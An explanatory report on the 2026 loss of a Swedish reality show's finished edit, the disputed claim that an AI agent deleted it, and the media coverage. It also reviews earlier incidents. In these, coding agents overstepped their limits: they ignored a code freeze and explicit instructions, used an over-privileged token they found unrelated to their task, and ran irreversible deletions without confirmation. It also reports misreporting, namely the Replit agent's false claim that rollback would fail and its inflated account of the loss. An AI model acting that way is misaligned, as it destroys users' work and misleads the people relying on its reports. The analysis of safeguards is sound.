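# The deleted season of The Challenge Sverige and the claim that an AI agent was responsible (October 2026)

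## The show, its makers and how a season is edited and stored

In October 2026 the Swedish broadcaster TV4 confirmed that it had lost the finished edit of the second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality competition, and moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027. Unnamed sources had told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent, a program built on a language model that carries out tasks by issuing commands, was responsible. Örn summarised their account for the news service Omni in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (2026). TV4 denied the claim and, after its own investigation, attributed the loss to human error and a failed backup, as Priestley reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (2026).

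### The format and its Swedish seasons

The American original, *The Challenge*, grew out of *The Real World*, a series that has put strangers in a shared house and filmed them since 1992. *The Challenge* moved to the streaming service Paramount+ in 2026 for its 42nd season (Thompson, 2026, *‘The Challenge’ moves to Paramount+ for season 42*). The contestants live together, are filmed almost constantly, and compete in hard physical contests for a cash prize. The Swedish version casts people viewers already know from other reality shows.

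A Swedish crew shot the first season in the spring of 2023 near Alaminos, a village in the Larnaca district of Cyprus. Cyprus Mail's *Swedish reality TV show wraps up shooting in Cyprus* (2023) reports that the crew shot more than 19 episodes in 23 days, worked with about 50 Cypriot professionals and expected to spend over €2.4 million in Cyprus before taxes. The cast came from programmes such as *Survivor* and *The Bachelor* and competed for €100,000, sometimes individually and sometimes in pairs. The crew expected the season to air at the beginning of 2024, but TV4 showed it from 12 August to 10 October 2024, about fifteen months after the shoot, in 20 episodes of about 44 minutes each. Scheduling probably explains much of that gap, but shooting a show like this also takes less time than the rest of its production.

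The production moved to the Swedish Baltic island of Gotland for the second season. TV4 presented the comedian Ahmed Berhan as the new host in early June 2026, according to Nyheter24's *Komikern Ahmed Berhan byter SVT mot TV4* (2026), a story from the news agency TT. Berhan had hosted *IFS – invandrare för svenskar* on the public broadcaster SVT and won TV4's *Förrädarna* in 2025. Twenty Swedish reality stars were to compete for 1 million kronor, close to the first season's prize, and the season was to appear on TV4's streaming service, TV4 Play, in the autumn. TT described the filming as already done, so by mid-October the editors had had the material for at least four months. The premiere was then a little over five weeks away.

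### TV4 and Mastiff

TV4 commissions, pays for and broadcasts the season, and the production company Mastiff makes it. Aftonbladet's sources said the files were deleted from a server on the production company's side. The public explanations of the cause came from TV4, although by the sources' account the deletion happened outside TV4's own organisation.

Mastiff's Swedish company belongs to Banijay, an international production group based in Paris. Señal News' *Banijay’s “All Against 1” heads to SVT in Sweden* (2021) calls it a Banijay company. A later Señal News article, *Rabbit Films' "Över Atlanten" breaks records on Sweden's Kanal 5*, credits "Mastiff Sweden (Banijay)" with a series that had reached its tenth season on a rival channel. Mastiff is an established supplier to several Swedish broadcasters.

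Online listings disagree about who produced the first season of *The Challenge Sverige*. Some name Mastiff and others name Green Olive Films, a Cypriot company. Film New Europe's *Swedish Reality TV Show Wraps Shooting in Cyprus* (2023) describes Green Olive Films as the local company servicing the shoot, and Invest Cyprus' *Cyprus makes history with first-ever cashback reality TV rebate* quotes an executive who calls it the "line producer partner". A line producer runs the budget, hiring and logistics of a shoot, here for a foreign company that owns the production. That largely explains the disagreement. Green Olive Films was almost certainly not the Swedish producer, but none of these reports names the company that was. The executive, Jacob Juhl, had once been head of programmes at Mastiff's Danish sister company and later worked for Banijay's Nordic arm. This is only weak evidence for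 Mastiff, because Juhl had by then moved from producing to line-producing. Mastiff is the most likely producer of the first season, and Aftonbladet's report names it as the producer of the second.

Aftonbladet, which published the AI claim, and TV4, which denied it, appear to share an owner, the Norwegian media group Schibsted. This makes it slightly harder to attribute the story to commercial rivalry. *TV4 kan få bot på 100.000 kroner for reporterlue* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) reports that Schibsted owns TV4, and *Trå start for Radio Aftonbladet* (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026) describes Aftonbladet's new radio station as a Schibsted venture.

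### From raw footage to finished episode

Raw footage is the unedited recordings from the cameras and microphones. A reality show produces a lot of it because nobody knows in advance when a quarrel or a confession will happen. Suppose that ten cameras run for eight hours a day for 23 days, the length of the first season's shoot. (The number of cameras and the hours are invented for illustration.) They would record 1,840 hours. Twenty episodes of 44 minutes come to less than 15 hours, so about one minute in 125 would be shown. One person watching for 40 hours a week would need 46 weeks to see everything once.

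The crew copy the recordings from the camera cards to disks, then typically to a production server, which is shared storage where the production's staff and tools can access its working files. Assistants synchronise the footage and sound from the different cameras and microphones, usually using timecode, a running clock stamped on every recording, and label the contents. Editors then select and arrange the material. Both this work and the files that hold it are called the edit.

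Modern editing software does not alter the recordings. When an editor shortens or moves a shot, the software saves the change in a project file, which lists the footage used, its order and any changes made to it. (Some programs spread this information over a folder of many small files.) Producers and the broadcaster watch a first version and ask for changes, often through several rounds. Once they have agreed on the cut, specialists adjust the colours, mix the sound and add graphics. Finally, the software exports the finished episode by reading the project file, fetching each piece of footage from the recordings, applying the changes and writing the result as a new video file.

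A single scene is enough to show where the value lies. Three cameras film a quarrel in a kitchen for 40 minutes, which gives two hours of footage. The editor makes a scene of 90 seconds out of it, and the project file then holds something like this:

| Order in scene | Recording | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Camera A | 12:04 | 12:34 | 30 seconds |
| 2 | Camera C | 31:10 | 31:25 | 15 seconds |
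| 3 | Camera B | 12:50 | 13:35 | 45 seconds |

The second piece is a shot of a contestant's face, filmed nearly nineteen minutes after the remark the contestant seems to react to in the edit. The editor found the shot by looking through the footage and trying alternatives.

If someone deletes only the exported episode, the editor can open the project file and export it again, which takes hours at most. If someone deletes only the project file, the episode can still air, but it is harder to change because the picture, music and graphics are combined in one file. If someone deletes both, the two hours of footage from the kitchen remain, but nothing on the server shows which 90 seconds the editor used, so the editor has to make the table again from the beginning. An editor who remembers the scene will be quicker the second time, but still has to find the pieces.

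If the average shot lasts four seconds (again an assumption), a 44-minute episode has 660 shots and a season of 20 episodes has 13,200, each with its own starting point, end point and place in the order. The music and sound mix are additional work. According to Örn's summary, Aftonbladet's sources spoke of many hundreds of days of work, which is believable for a team of editors on a season of this size.

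The project files that hold this work are small because they need only a short entry for each shot. At 50 megabits per second, a common rate for broadcast cameras, the 1,840 hours of footage in the example fill about 41 terabytes, and the project files take up a tiny fraction of that. A folder that looks negligible in a list sorted by size can therefore contain most of the work the production has paid its editors for.

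TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, told Aftonbladet that the raw material survives, as Priestley reported, and that the season has to be recut. A recut makes sense only if neither the exported episodes nor the project files remained usable. With usable exports, TV4 could have kept its premiere, and with usable project files, Mastiff could have exported the episodes again.

A backup, a separate copy of files kept for restoring them after a loss, should have made the recut unnecessary. A backup of an edit also has to be recent, because a project file from six weeks ago restores the season only as it stood then.

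### What an AI agent can do on a server

A language model by itself only produces text. To make an agent of it, a developer wraps it in a program that runs some of that text as commands on a computer and feeds the results back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished. For example, an agent told to free up space on a production server might first list the folders and their sizes. Once the model receives the list, it may output a command to delete a folder called "old exports", which the program then runs. A person sees the command beforehand only if the developer or the user has set the agent up to stop and ask. Files deleted by a typed command also generally skip the recycle bin that catches files deleted with a mouse.

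Whether such a command succeeds depends on permissions, which determine the files a person or program may read, change or delete. The server checks the permissions of the account making each request before acting on it. In a cautious setup, the editors' accounts can read the raw footage but not change it, and have wider rights only in the folders with the project files. An agent can have its own account with even narrower rights, such as permission to read everything but write to only one folder.

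In practice it is quicker to run the agent under the account of the employee who uses it. The agent then has all of that employee's rights, and the server handles its commands just as it would the employee's. On many systems, permission to change the contents of a folder includes permission to delete the files in it. An account that has to save new versions of a project can then usually delete the old ones, and an account that has to move files must be able to remove them from their original folder.

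Aftonbladet's phrase, in Priestley's translation, was that Mastiff had "let an AI agent into the server". That would mean someone gave an agent the use of an account, but the phrase doesn't specify which account or what rights it had. The pattern of the loss doesn't help much either. One would expect a deleted edit and intact raw footage if the account could write to the project folders but only read the recordings, or if the production kept its recordings somewhere else, and the pattern fits a person deleting the files as well as it fits an agent.

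## Earlier cases in which AI agents deleted data, July 2025 to September 2026

When Aftonbladet's report appeared on 14 October 2026, the press had been publishing stories for fifteen months about AI agents that deleted people's data. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, 2026) called it common for an agent to run amok and even more fashionable to blame an AI when things go wrong. *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season* (Prada, 2026) opened with a case from April, in which an agent running on Anthropic's model Claude deleted a small firm's database, and presented the Swedish loss as a repeat of it. The firm got its data back, and Prada mistakenly described the April loss as one of program code.

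Agents had also become common tools by then, at least among programmers. In March, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that AI was generating 70% to 90% of the company's code.

Landymore's remark about blame fits the Swedish case poorly. A company that has lost its own files has a motive to blame an AI, but here unnamed sources blamed the AI and the broadcaster rejected the claim. The earlier cases are relevant to the report mainly because they show that an agent can do what the sources described.

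### Test work that reached live data

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses, was building an app with Replit's AI agent. He described in ordinary language what the app should do and the agent wrote the code, which programmers call vibe coding. After nine days the agent deleted the app's live database, which held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had declared a freeze, meaning nothing was to change, and had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

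The agent could reach the live records because Replit at that time gave each app a single database. The agent tried out its changes on the same database that held the real data, and SaaStr admits that nobody there had realised this. (Replit now connects the agent's sessions to a separate development database.)

80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* reproduces chat messages in which the agent identified the command as `npm run db:push`. A command with this name usually runs a tool, in this case Drizzle, that changes a database's tables to match the description in the app's code, and it can remove tables in the process. The agent wrote that the command had looked safe because the database had appeared empty and Drizzle had reported no changes to make.

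That explanation is incomplete because the chat doesn't show whether something had emptied the database before the command ran or the agent had misread the results of its queries. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company’s database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed publicly that the agent had deleted data from the live database. Masad called the deletion unacceptable.

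The agent also wrongly wrote that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried one and got the data back. The agent put the loss at months of work, although Lemkin had been building for nine days.

The April 2026 case that Prada recalled is the best documented, because both PocketOS, which lost the data, and the hosting company Railway, which stored them, published accounts. PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April its agent, the coding program Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a test copy of the system where developers try out changes. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, describes how the agent ran into login details that did not match and deleted a volume, a block of storage at Railway,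 to fix the problem.

For that, it needed a token, a string of characters that works as a password for programs. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web addresses, but Railway's server accepted it for any operation. The agent sent a single request containing the instruction `volumeDelete`, and the server deleted the volume, which held the live database. Crane said the deletion took nine seconds.

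Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* and prints the same request, with the same volume number. Abdelwahab confirms that the token gave access to everything in the account and that the deletion ran immediately, with no way to undo it. A person who deleted the same volume in Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to reverse the deletion.

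Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about who was at fault for the token. Crane wrote that every Railway token carried full rights and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab listed narrower types that already existed, but conceded that Railway's setup process did not make the right choice obvious. On either account, PocketOS was storing a token with far more rights than its purpose required. People on social media objected that PocketOS had given the agent too much access. Crane replied that the agent had found the access by itself, Information Age reported.

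Crane and Abdelwahab also differ on the backups. Crane, writing some thirty hours after the deletion, believed that the recent ones had been deleted with the volume. PocketOS had restored a copy three months old, and rental firms had no record of bookings for people who were arriving to collect cars. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps further copies at another site in case of disaster. The outcome supports Abdelwahab's account. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that Railway confirmed by email that it had restored the data, and Crane later posted that Railway had recovered the recent data.

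In July 2026, another agent, running on Claude Opus 5, mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it, according to Antipov (2026) in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had given the agent unlimited rights, and backups saved only part of the data.

### Commands that hit the wrong files

The Swedish claim concerned files in folders on a server, and several cases come closer to that than a deleted database does.

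In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager at the security firm Cyware, asked Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through typed commands, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. The agent's command to create the folder failed. According to *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the agent carried on as if the folder existed. Gupta later described the result in a post that Slashdot relayed.

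Gupta later worked out that the files were lost because of a quirk of Windows, which a report in the AI Incident Database explains. If someone tells Windows to move a file to a folder that does not exist, Windows renames the file with the folder's name. Suppose the agent moves three files, "notes", "plan" and "budget", to a missing folder called "project". Windows renames "notes" to "project", then does the same with "plan" and "budget", overwriting the previous file each time. Each step looks like a successful move, but only one file remains, named "project" and with the contents of "budget". Gupta could not find the folder and asked the agent to undo the move, but there was no folder to move anything back from.

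Google's Antigravity, a programming environment with a built-in agent, emptied a user's drive in late 2025. The user, who gave the name Tassos M., needed to restart the server of an unfinished app and first had to clear its cache, a store of temporary files. The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*. `rmdir` removes a folder, `/s` includes everything inside it, `/q` skips the confirmation prompt, and `d:\` is the entire drive. A correct command would have been almost the same but ended with the location of the cache folder.

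According to a report in the AI Incident Database, Tassos had turned on Turbo mode, which lets the agent run commands without asking, and accepted some of the responsibility. Recovery largely failed, but most of the lost files also existed on another drive. Tassos published the agent's messages and an 11-minute video of the damage, which Windows Central describes as an attempt to answer suspicions that a Google competitor had made up the story. Another user wrote in a post on Google's forum, *CRITICAL BUG*, that Antigravity had wiped a laptop's whole C: drive on 21 July 2026, but the claim rests on that user's account alone.

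The case closest in time to the Swedish one became public less than three weeks before it. On 25 September 2026, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* described how Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 of a developer's working files in 103 seconds. The developer, called Craig in the agent's messages, wanted to repair software for analysing old stock-option data. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) gives the fullest account. Craig told the agent to copy the files, repair and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first ten of the eleven repair jobs went well.

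The last job was to rebuild the test area that held the copies, which involved clearing it out. The area contained 614 junctions, which look like folders but only point to folders elsewhere, in this case the originals. The agent's clean-up treated the junctions as real folders, followed them and deleted what it found there. The clean-up deleted about 55,550 files. About 7,300 of these were meant to go, and Craig had told the agent to leave the rest alone.

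The clean-up also reached the project's Git repository, which keeps older versions of files so that programmers can restore them. The file names survived, but the contents did not. According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, other developers criticised Craig for having no copy on another machine. A reader who read this in late September would have found little to doubt in a story about a vanished television season, because it also involved a large body of work in folders and no usable backup.

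### How an agent comes to delete the wrong thing

The model behind an agent has no information about the server beyond the text it has received. If that text suggests that a volume belongs to the test system, the model can output a command to delete it, whatever the volume actually holds. An editor who has worked on a season for four months knows which folder contains the finished episodes, but an agent has to check each time and may issue the command without checking.

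In the cases above, the agents ran commands based on false assumptions that a quick check would have caught. Gemini CLI could have listed the contents of the new folder before moving a second file into it. Craig's agent could have checked which of the 614 folders were Windows junctions. PocketOS's agent wrote, in the message Crane published, that it had wrongly guessed the deletion would affect only the test system.

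Abdelwahab adds that a person who runs a command knows why they are running it, while an agent works from an interpretation of the task that can drift as it works. People who notice a mistake also tend to stop and ask for help, whereas agents often keep going and make things worse. Railway had an interest in this explanation, since its own server had carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. But the explanation fits the PocketOS case, in which the agent's task had nothing to do with deleting a database.

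An agent's wrong assumption does little damage if the agent lacks the permissions to act on it, but Replit's agent could access the live records, Antigravity's could empty a whole drive, and the one at PocketOS found a key to the entire account.

Written instructions are a poor substitute for narrower permissions. Lemkin had forbidden any changes, PocketOS had explicit safety rules in its project settings, and Craig had told the agent to leave the originals alone. A model processes such a rule as more text, which makes a forbidden command less likely but cannot block it. Crane concluded from this that the instructions vendors write for their models are advisory and enforce nothing. Even an agent that tries to obey the rule "do not touch the live files" can delete them all if it mistakes them for test files.

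These commands also ran without a final confirmation. Railway's server ran the request immediately, `/q` turned off the Windows confirmation prompt, and Turbo mode gave the user no chance to object. Nobody can interrupt a deletion that takes nine seconds, and 103 seconds leaves little more chance unless someone is already watching.

The lasting damage depended mostly on whether there were other copies that the agent could not reach. Craig's file history was on the same machine as the files, and the clean-up destroyed both. PocketOS lost access to its ordinary backups when the volume they were attached to was deleted. Tassos had a second drive that the command did not affect, Railway had copies at another site, and Lemkin could still use a rollback.

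An employee with broad permissions, a wrong idea of what a folder contains and no working backup can also empty a server with the command that emptied the D: drive. The agents were faster, and at least one looked for a key that a person doing the same job would probably have left alone.

### What supports each account

The cases differ a good deal in how well outsiders can check them.

| Case | Who reported it | What supports the account | What became of the data |
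|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Jason Lemkin | The agent's messages, with the command; public admission by Replit's chief executive | Recovered |
| Gemini CLI, July 2025 | Anuraag Gupta | The agent's messages; Gupta's analysis of the commands | Lost, except for the last file moved |
| Antigravity, late 2025 | Tassos M. | The agent's messages; a video of the damage | Largely lost from the drive; most of it existed elsewhere |
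| PocketOS, April 2026 | Jer Crane | The exact request; the agent's messages; Railway's own account | Recovered |
| Claude Code, September 2026 | A developer addressed as Craig | A Reddit post, since deleted | 48,218 working files deleted; no copy on another machine |

The evidence is strongest for the Replit and PocketOS cases, because companies that ran the systems confirmed the deletions even though this embarrassed them. It is weakest of the five for the September case, because all the articles about it trace back to one Reddit post that is no longer visible, although the figures are precise and the error is technically plausible. According to InternetUA, the post probably disappeared because it contained a photograph of a screen, which would not be evidence that the account is false.

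Headlines about these cases often quoted the agents' apologies, which are weaker evidence than they seem. A model writes an apology in reply to an angry user, when agreement is the easiest text to produce. Live Science similarly notes that models generate such text from patterns and that studies have found agents flattering their users. The Replit agent that wrote the famous confession also made the false statement about the rollback in the same conversation. The most useful parts of the apologies are details that someone can check against a record, such as the volume number in Crane's post, which also appears in Railway's account.

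Each of the five accounts also came from the person who had been using the agent. They knew the task, had the messages on screen and had lost something of their own. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources described a deletion on a company's server.

### How common such deletions are

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security products, including some for AI, so it benefits from a high count. A bigger problem is that the count alone doesn't show how often agents cause damage. If agents had carried out a billion tasks in the period (a number invented for illustration), 188 cases would be about one in five million. The true rate would be higher if some cases were never disclosed, and companies have good reason not to disclose them.

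Experiments can avoid the problem of unreported cases. In a February 2026 preprint described by Information Age, researchers at MIT, Harvard, Stanford and other American universities gave agents access to file systems, email and other online accounts. Some of the agents took destructive actions on the systems, and some disclosed sensitive information. The experiment shows that agents also behave this way under observation, but not how often they would do so at a production company. Information Age also cites a survey by the security firm Rubrik, in which 86% of more than 1,600 IT and security leaders expected agents to outpace their organisations' safeguards within a year. Such expectations help to explain why a report like Aftonbladet's met so little disbelief.

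Even a reliable estimate of how often agents delete files by mistake would not be enough to judge a particular deletion, because people make the same mistake. Suppose, with figures that are again invented, that a company's staff delete files 1,000 times for every time an agent does, and that the agent is ten times as likely to pick the wrong ones. Human mistakes would still outnumber the agent's by 100 to 1. At a company where agents do most of the file cleanup, agents' mistakes could easily outnumber people's. Estimating the odds that an agent was responsible at Mastiff would require knowing how much of the file handling on its server, if any, the company had given to agents.

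## 14 October 2026: Aftonbladet's report and TV4's reply

Aftonbladet, one of Sweden's two big evening tabloids, published its report in its entertainment section on the morning of 14 October 2026. The headline, *The Challenge Sverige raderad av AI bara veckor innan premiären* ("The Challenge Sverige deleted by AI just weeks before the premiere"), presented the AI's role as fact, although the claim rested on what the paper's sources said. Elmelund (2026) wrote in *Medie*, for the Danish tabloid B.T., that these sources were unnamed.

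### What the sources claimed

In Örn's Swedish summary, which Omni published at 11:11, the sources made four claims:

1. Mastiff let an AI agent into the server that held the finished edit.
2. The agent deleted the whole project.
3. There was no way to recreate it.
4. Many hundreds of days of work were gone.

Örn put the first two in the verb form *ska ha*, which Swedish journalists use for other people's allegations. It roughly means "is said to have" and is easily lost in translation.

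The claim about access is the vaguest of the four. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show before premiere* dates the access to when Mastiff was putting the final touches to the season, and so does Prada, but Örn's summary doesn't mention this. If the timing is right, most of the remaining work was probably on colour, sound, graphics and exports. Those jobs involve writing, moving and replacing large files, so an agent helping with them would have had an ordinary reason to have access to the finished episodes.

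"The whole project" (*hela projektet*) could mean the season in general or, as an editor's term, the project files. Losing those files would also explain why a recut was needed. Ålandstidningen's *Tekniskt haveri* (2026), a TT news agency story, has a weaker version, in which Aftonbladet reported that large parts of the programme had been deleted. TV4's programme director later said that everything had to be recut from scratch, which supports the stronger version.

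The "many hundreds of days" probably means the combined working days of everyone on the edit. Eight editors (an invented number) working five days a week for four months would work nearly 700 days in total. Landymore described the figure as a year's worth of work and Prada as weeks of editing, but neither description is a good guide to what the sources said.

Omni, linking to the Aftonbladet article, adds that, according to the sources, several hundred people would have to keep working on the programme. Landymore also reports that hundreds of people are recutting the season. That number can't be right if it covers only the editing. Three hundred people could in principle redo 900 days of work in three days. Editing doesn't divide up that neatly, but with so many people TV4 would hardly have had to give up a premiere more than five weeks away. The number may include everyone involved in the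 production, or the sources may have exaggerated.

### The sources and the missing details

Aftonbladet cited sources in the plural, but it is not publicly known whether they worked at Mastiff, TV4 or somewhere else, or whether any of them saw the deletion. Aftonbladet is unlikely to clarify this, because Swedish law, with few exceptions, forbids journalists to reveal a source who has asked for anonymity. Employees of a private company have reason to ask for it, since they may lose their jobs for talking.

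The sources correctly said that the edit was gone, that nobody could restore it, and that the season had to be cut again, all of which TV4 confirmed. At least one source therefore had good information from inside the production. This lends only some weight to the AI claim, because an editor who found the folders empty would know that the season was gone but might have only a colleague's word for the cause.

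Örn, Elmelund, Landymore and Priestley retold Aftonbladet's report in three languages. None of them names the agent's product, its task, its permissions or the person who connected it to the server, and none mentions an audit log or any other record of the deletion. Aftonbladet almost certainly didn't name the product, since these reporters would hardly have left the name out. Unlike reporters covering the Replit case, they therefore had no AI company to ask for confirmation.

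The date of the deletion is missing too. Prada wrote that the AI wiped the season five weeks before it was due to air, but that is roughly the time between Aftonbladet's article and the planned premiere. The files must have disappeared earlier, because the production had already told TV4 about the loss when TV4 first answered the paper.

### Ternstedt confirms a breakdown

The show's press officer, Ludvig Ternstedt, gave that first answer, which Örn's summary already included. TV4 confirmed that a "technical breakdown" (*tekniskt haveri*) had forced it to postpone the season, but did not know of the claims about AI. Ternstedt called the delay a great shame and said there was not much anyone could do about it for now.

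Elmelund quotes a more informative part of the answer, in Danish translation. Ternstedt said that the production had told TV4 that edited material had disappeared because of a technical fault, and that TV4 therefore had to have it edited again.

Ternstedt was passing on what the production had said. None of these reports quotes anyone at Mastiff or its owner, Banijay, so this brief account is the closest thing to a public statement from Mastiff. The Swedish word *haveri*, which is used for shipwrecks and plane crashes as well as broken machines, describes the damage better than the cause. A "technical fault" could be a failed disk, a badly written script, an AI agent's command or a backup that had stopped running.

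Ternstedt, a press officer who had heard only that there was a technical fault, did not deny that an agent was responsible and could not have ruled it out. People who read the story late that morning saw a fairly specific accusation from unnamed sources, and TV4 had confirmed the damage without offering another explanation of who or what had caused it.

### Lindqvist denies that an AI agent was to blame

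Mia Lindqvist, TV4's programme director, gave Aftonbladet the second answer after the paper had first published the story. Landymore quotes it at the greatest length, from a machine translation. Lindqvist said the loss was not caused by an "AI agent that acted independently". She said most production companies now use AI, but called that a completely different matter. She attributed the loss to the "human factor" and "not AI". The big problem, she said, was that the production company's backup had not worked, so everything had to be recut. She said the raw footage still existed, so they had lost only time.

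| Claim by Aftonbladet's sources | Ternstedt's answer | Lindqvist's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mastiff let an AI agent into the server | TV4 did not know of any AI involvement | Most production companies use AI in their work, but that is a different matter |
| The agent deleted the finished season | A technical fault made edited material disappear | The cause was the human factor, not AI; no AI agent acted independently |
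| Nobody could restore it | The material has to be edited again | The backup did not work; the raw footage survives |
| Many hundreds of days of work were lost | No figure | No figure, but the recut costs time |

"The human factor" is an everyday Swedish phrase for human error. Priestley and C21Media's *TV4 blames human error rather than rogue AI for Challenge Sweden delay* both translate it that way. The phrase does not indicate what the person did. The word "independently" needs more caution, because it comes from a machine translation and much depends on it. Landymore thought the answer as a whole did not rule out AI involvement.

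TV4 changed its explanation from a technical breakdown to human error within a day. Both explanations could be true if someone deleted the files by mistake and the backup then turned out not to work. Neither Landymore nor Priestley quotes anyone at TV4 explaining the change, and both TV4 representatives were describing events on another company's server.

Lindqvist had answered by 23:03 Swedish time, when Landymore's article appeared, and probably much earlier. Elmelund's article, published at 13:05, quotes only Ternstedt. Euronews' *Did an AI agent delete an entire season* (2026), timestamped 15:46, already calls the AI claims "disputed". An editor would be unlikely to choose that word just because a press officer had not heard of the claims. Lindqvist therefore most likely answered between 13:05 and 15:46, or a little earlier if Elmelund was working from an older version of Aftonbladet's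 article.

The timing also affects how much confidence the denial and the investigation behind it deserve. TV4 had not known of the AI claims that morning. If Lindqvist answered by 15:46, TV4 had only a few hours to look into them. That was enough time to ask Mastiff what had happened and perhaps to find out which account had deleted the files, but very little for outsiders to examine a server. TV4 may have investigated further in the following days, but neither Priestley nor Landymore describes what it checked.

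### The postponement and Berhan's reaction

None of the reports gives a 2027 date for the postponed premiere. Aftonbladet published its report 39 days before the original date of 22 November. (Elmelund gives that date as 22 September, although September had already passed when the article appeared.) The first edit had taken four months or more, so even a much faster second edit would have been hard to finish in time.

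TV4 would not have needed every episode by 22 November. The first season ran for about two months, and at the same pace the second would have ended around 20 January, so in theory the editors could have finished the later episodes while the earlier ones aired. That would have been a considerable risk for a production that had just lost its files. Editors of a reality competition also usually want to know how they will tell the whole season's story before they finish the first episode.

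The host, Ahmed Berhan, heard the news from Aftonbladet. According to Landymore, Berhan laughed, asked whether it was true, and said that he had known AI would be "the death of me". Prada, who links to a second Aftonbladet article about Berhan's reaction, also reports him joking that some days you have to accept that you are living in a sitcom. TechRadar put the "death of me" joke in a headline. Berhan's question shows that he was hearing about the loss for the first time, and that joke was a response to what the reporter had just told him about AI, so it is not evidence of what deleted the files.

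## How the story spread and was corrected, 14 to 19 October 2026

Other newsrooms could read TV4's denial on 14 October, most likely by mid-afternoon. Most of the headlines compared below still named AI as the cause over the next two days, usually with the word "reportedly". Trade magazines were leading with TV4's version by 19 October.

### The headlines

Örn's headline for Omni stated as fact that an AI agent had deleted a whole season. The article's first sentence repeated the claim before crediting Aftonbladet's sources. Elmelund began the B.T. headline with *Medie*, so Danish readers could see that the claim came from another news outlet. Ålandstidningen's headline on the TT story opened with "technical breakdown", the explanation TV4's press officer had given, and reported the postponement without taking a position on AI.

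The English-language sites mostly hedged. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show* and Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* used "reportedly", and Landymore, writing for Futurism, used "blamed". Utley (2026) also used "reportedly" in *An Entire Season Of The Challenge Reportedly Got Deleted By AI*, published by the entertainment site CinemaBlend more than two days after Lindqvist had answered Aftonbladet. The word was accurate, since a newspaper had reported the deletion, but it did not indicate that the broadcaster had since denied it.

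Euronews and Prada, in Vice, presented the claim as a question. On the French site Journal du Geek, Rahouadj (2026) stated in the headline, *Une saison entière supprimée par une IA*, that an AI had deleted the season. In the line below, Rahouadj asked whether AI or human error was responsible and called the question open.

| Outlet | Date | Cause given in the headline | TV4's denial |
|---|---|---|---|
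| Omni, by Örn | 14 October, 11:11 | An AI agent, as fact | None; the text quotes TV4 on a "technical breakdown" |
| B.T., by Elmelund | 14 October, 13:05 | AI, according to another outlet | None; the text quotes TV4 on a technical fault |
| Euronews | 14 October, 15:46 | A question: did an AI agent do it? | The page title calls the AI claims "disputed" |
| TechRadar | 14 October | A "rogue" AI agent, "reportedly" | Not in the headline or the summary, which mentions a "technical breakdown" |
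| Futurism, by Landymore | 14 October, 23:03 | An AI agent, "blamed" | Halfway through the text |
| Tom's Hardware | 15 October | An "unsupervised" AI agent, "reportedly" | In the second paragraph |
| Vice, by Prada | 15 October | A question: did AI really do it? | Directly under the headline, but nowhere in the text |
| Journal du Geek, by Rahouadj | 16 October | AI, as fact | The line under the headline mentions human error as a possibility |
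| CinemaBlend, by Utley | 16 October | AI, "reportedly" | Not in the headline |
| C21Media | By 19 October | Human error | In the headline |
| TVBEurope, by Priestley | 19 October | Not AI | In the headline and the text |

The Vice article is the strangest of these. The line under its headline gives TV4's explanation of human error and a failed backup, but Prada then writes that an AI agent deleted the season and never mentions that TV4 disagrees. This mismatch was already there twelve minutes after publication, so it probably didn't result from a later correction.

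The publisher Future owns four of the outlets: TechRadar, Tom's Hardware, CinemaBlend and TVBEurope. Within six days, it published three articles reporting the AI claim and a fourth headlined *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

### Details that writers added

TechRadar called the agent "rogue" and Tom's Hardware called it "unsupervised", but in Örn's summary, Aftonbladet's sources used neither word. An agent can also empty the wrong folder while an employee is watching, or because an employee told it to. C21Media and Priestley then also used "rogue" in describing TV4's denial. Denying that a rogue agent deleted the files is narrower than denying that any agent did.

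Tom's Hardware also noted that nobody had reported what the agent was doing on the server. It suggested file management, because the agent had permissions to handle files. The only evidence for those permissions was the claim that the agent had deleted files, so the guess depends on the sources being right and can't count as support for them.

The meaning of Euronews' English title changed in translation. The title says the season was lost "amid disputed AI claims", which leaves open how the claims relate to the loss. Euronews also published the article in twelve other languages. The Spanish version, *TV4 pierde toda una temporada de 'reality' sueco* (2026), went up 75 seconds after the English one. Its headline says TV4 lost the season *tras polémica por la IA*, "after controversy over AI", although the controversy began only after Aftonbladet reported the loss. The change is more serious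 in the German version, *Schwedische Realityshow* (2026), which says the season was deleted *nach umstrittener KI-Panne*, "after a disputed AI mishap". This suggests that a mishap involving AI certainly happened and that only the details are disputed. It can also be read as saying that the mishap caused the deletion.

Other slips are smaller:

- Örn called *The Challenge* a new programme, although this was its second Swedish season.
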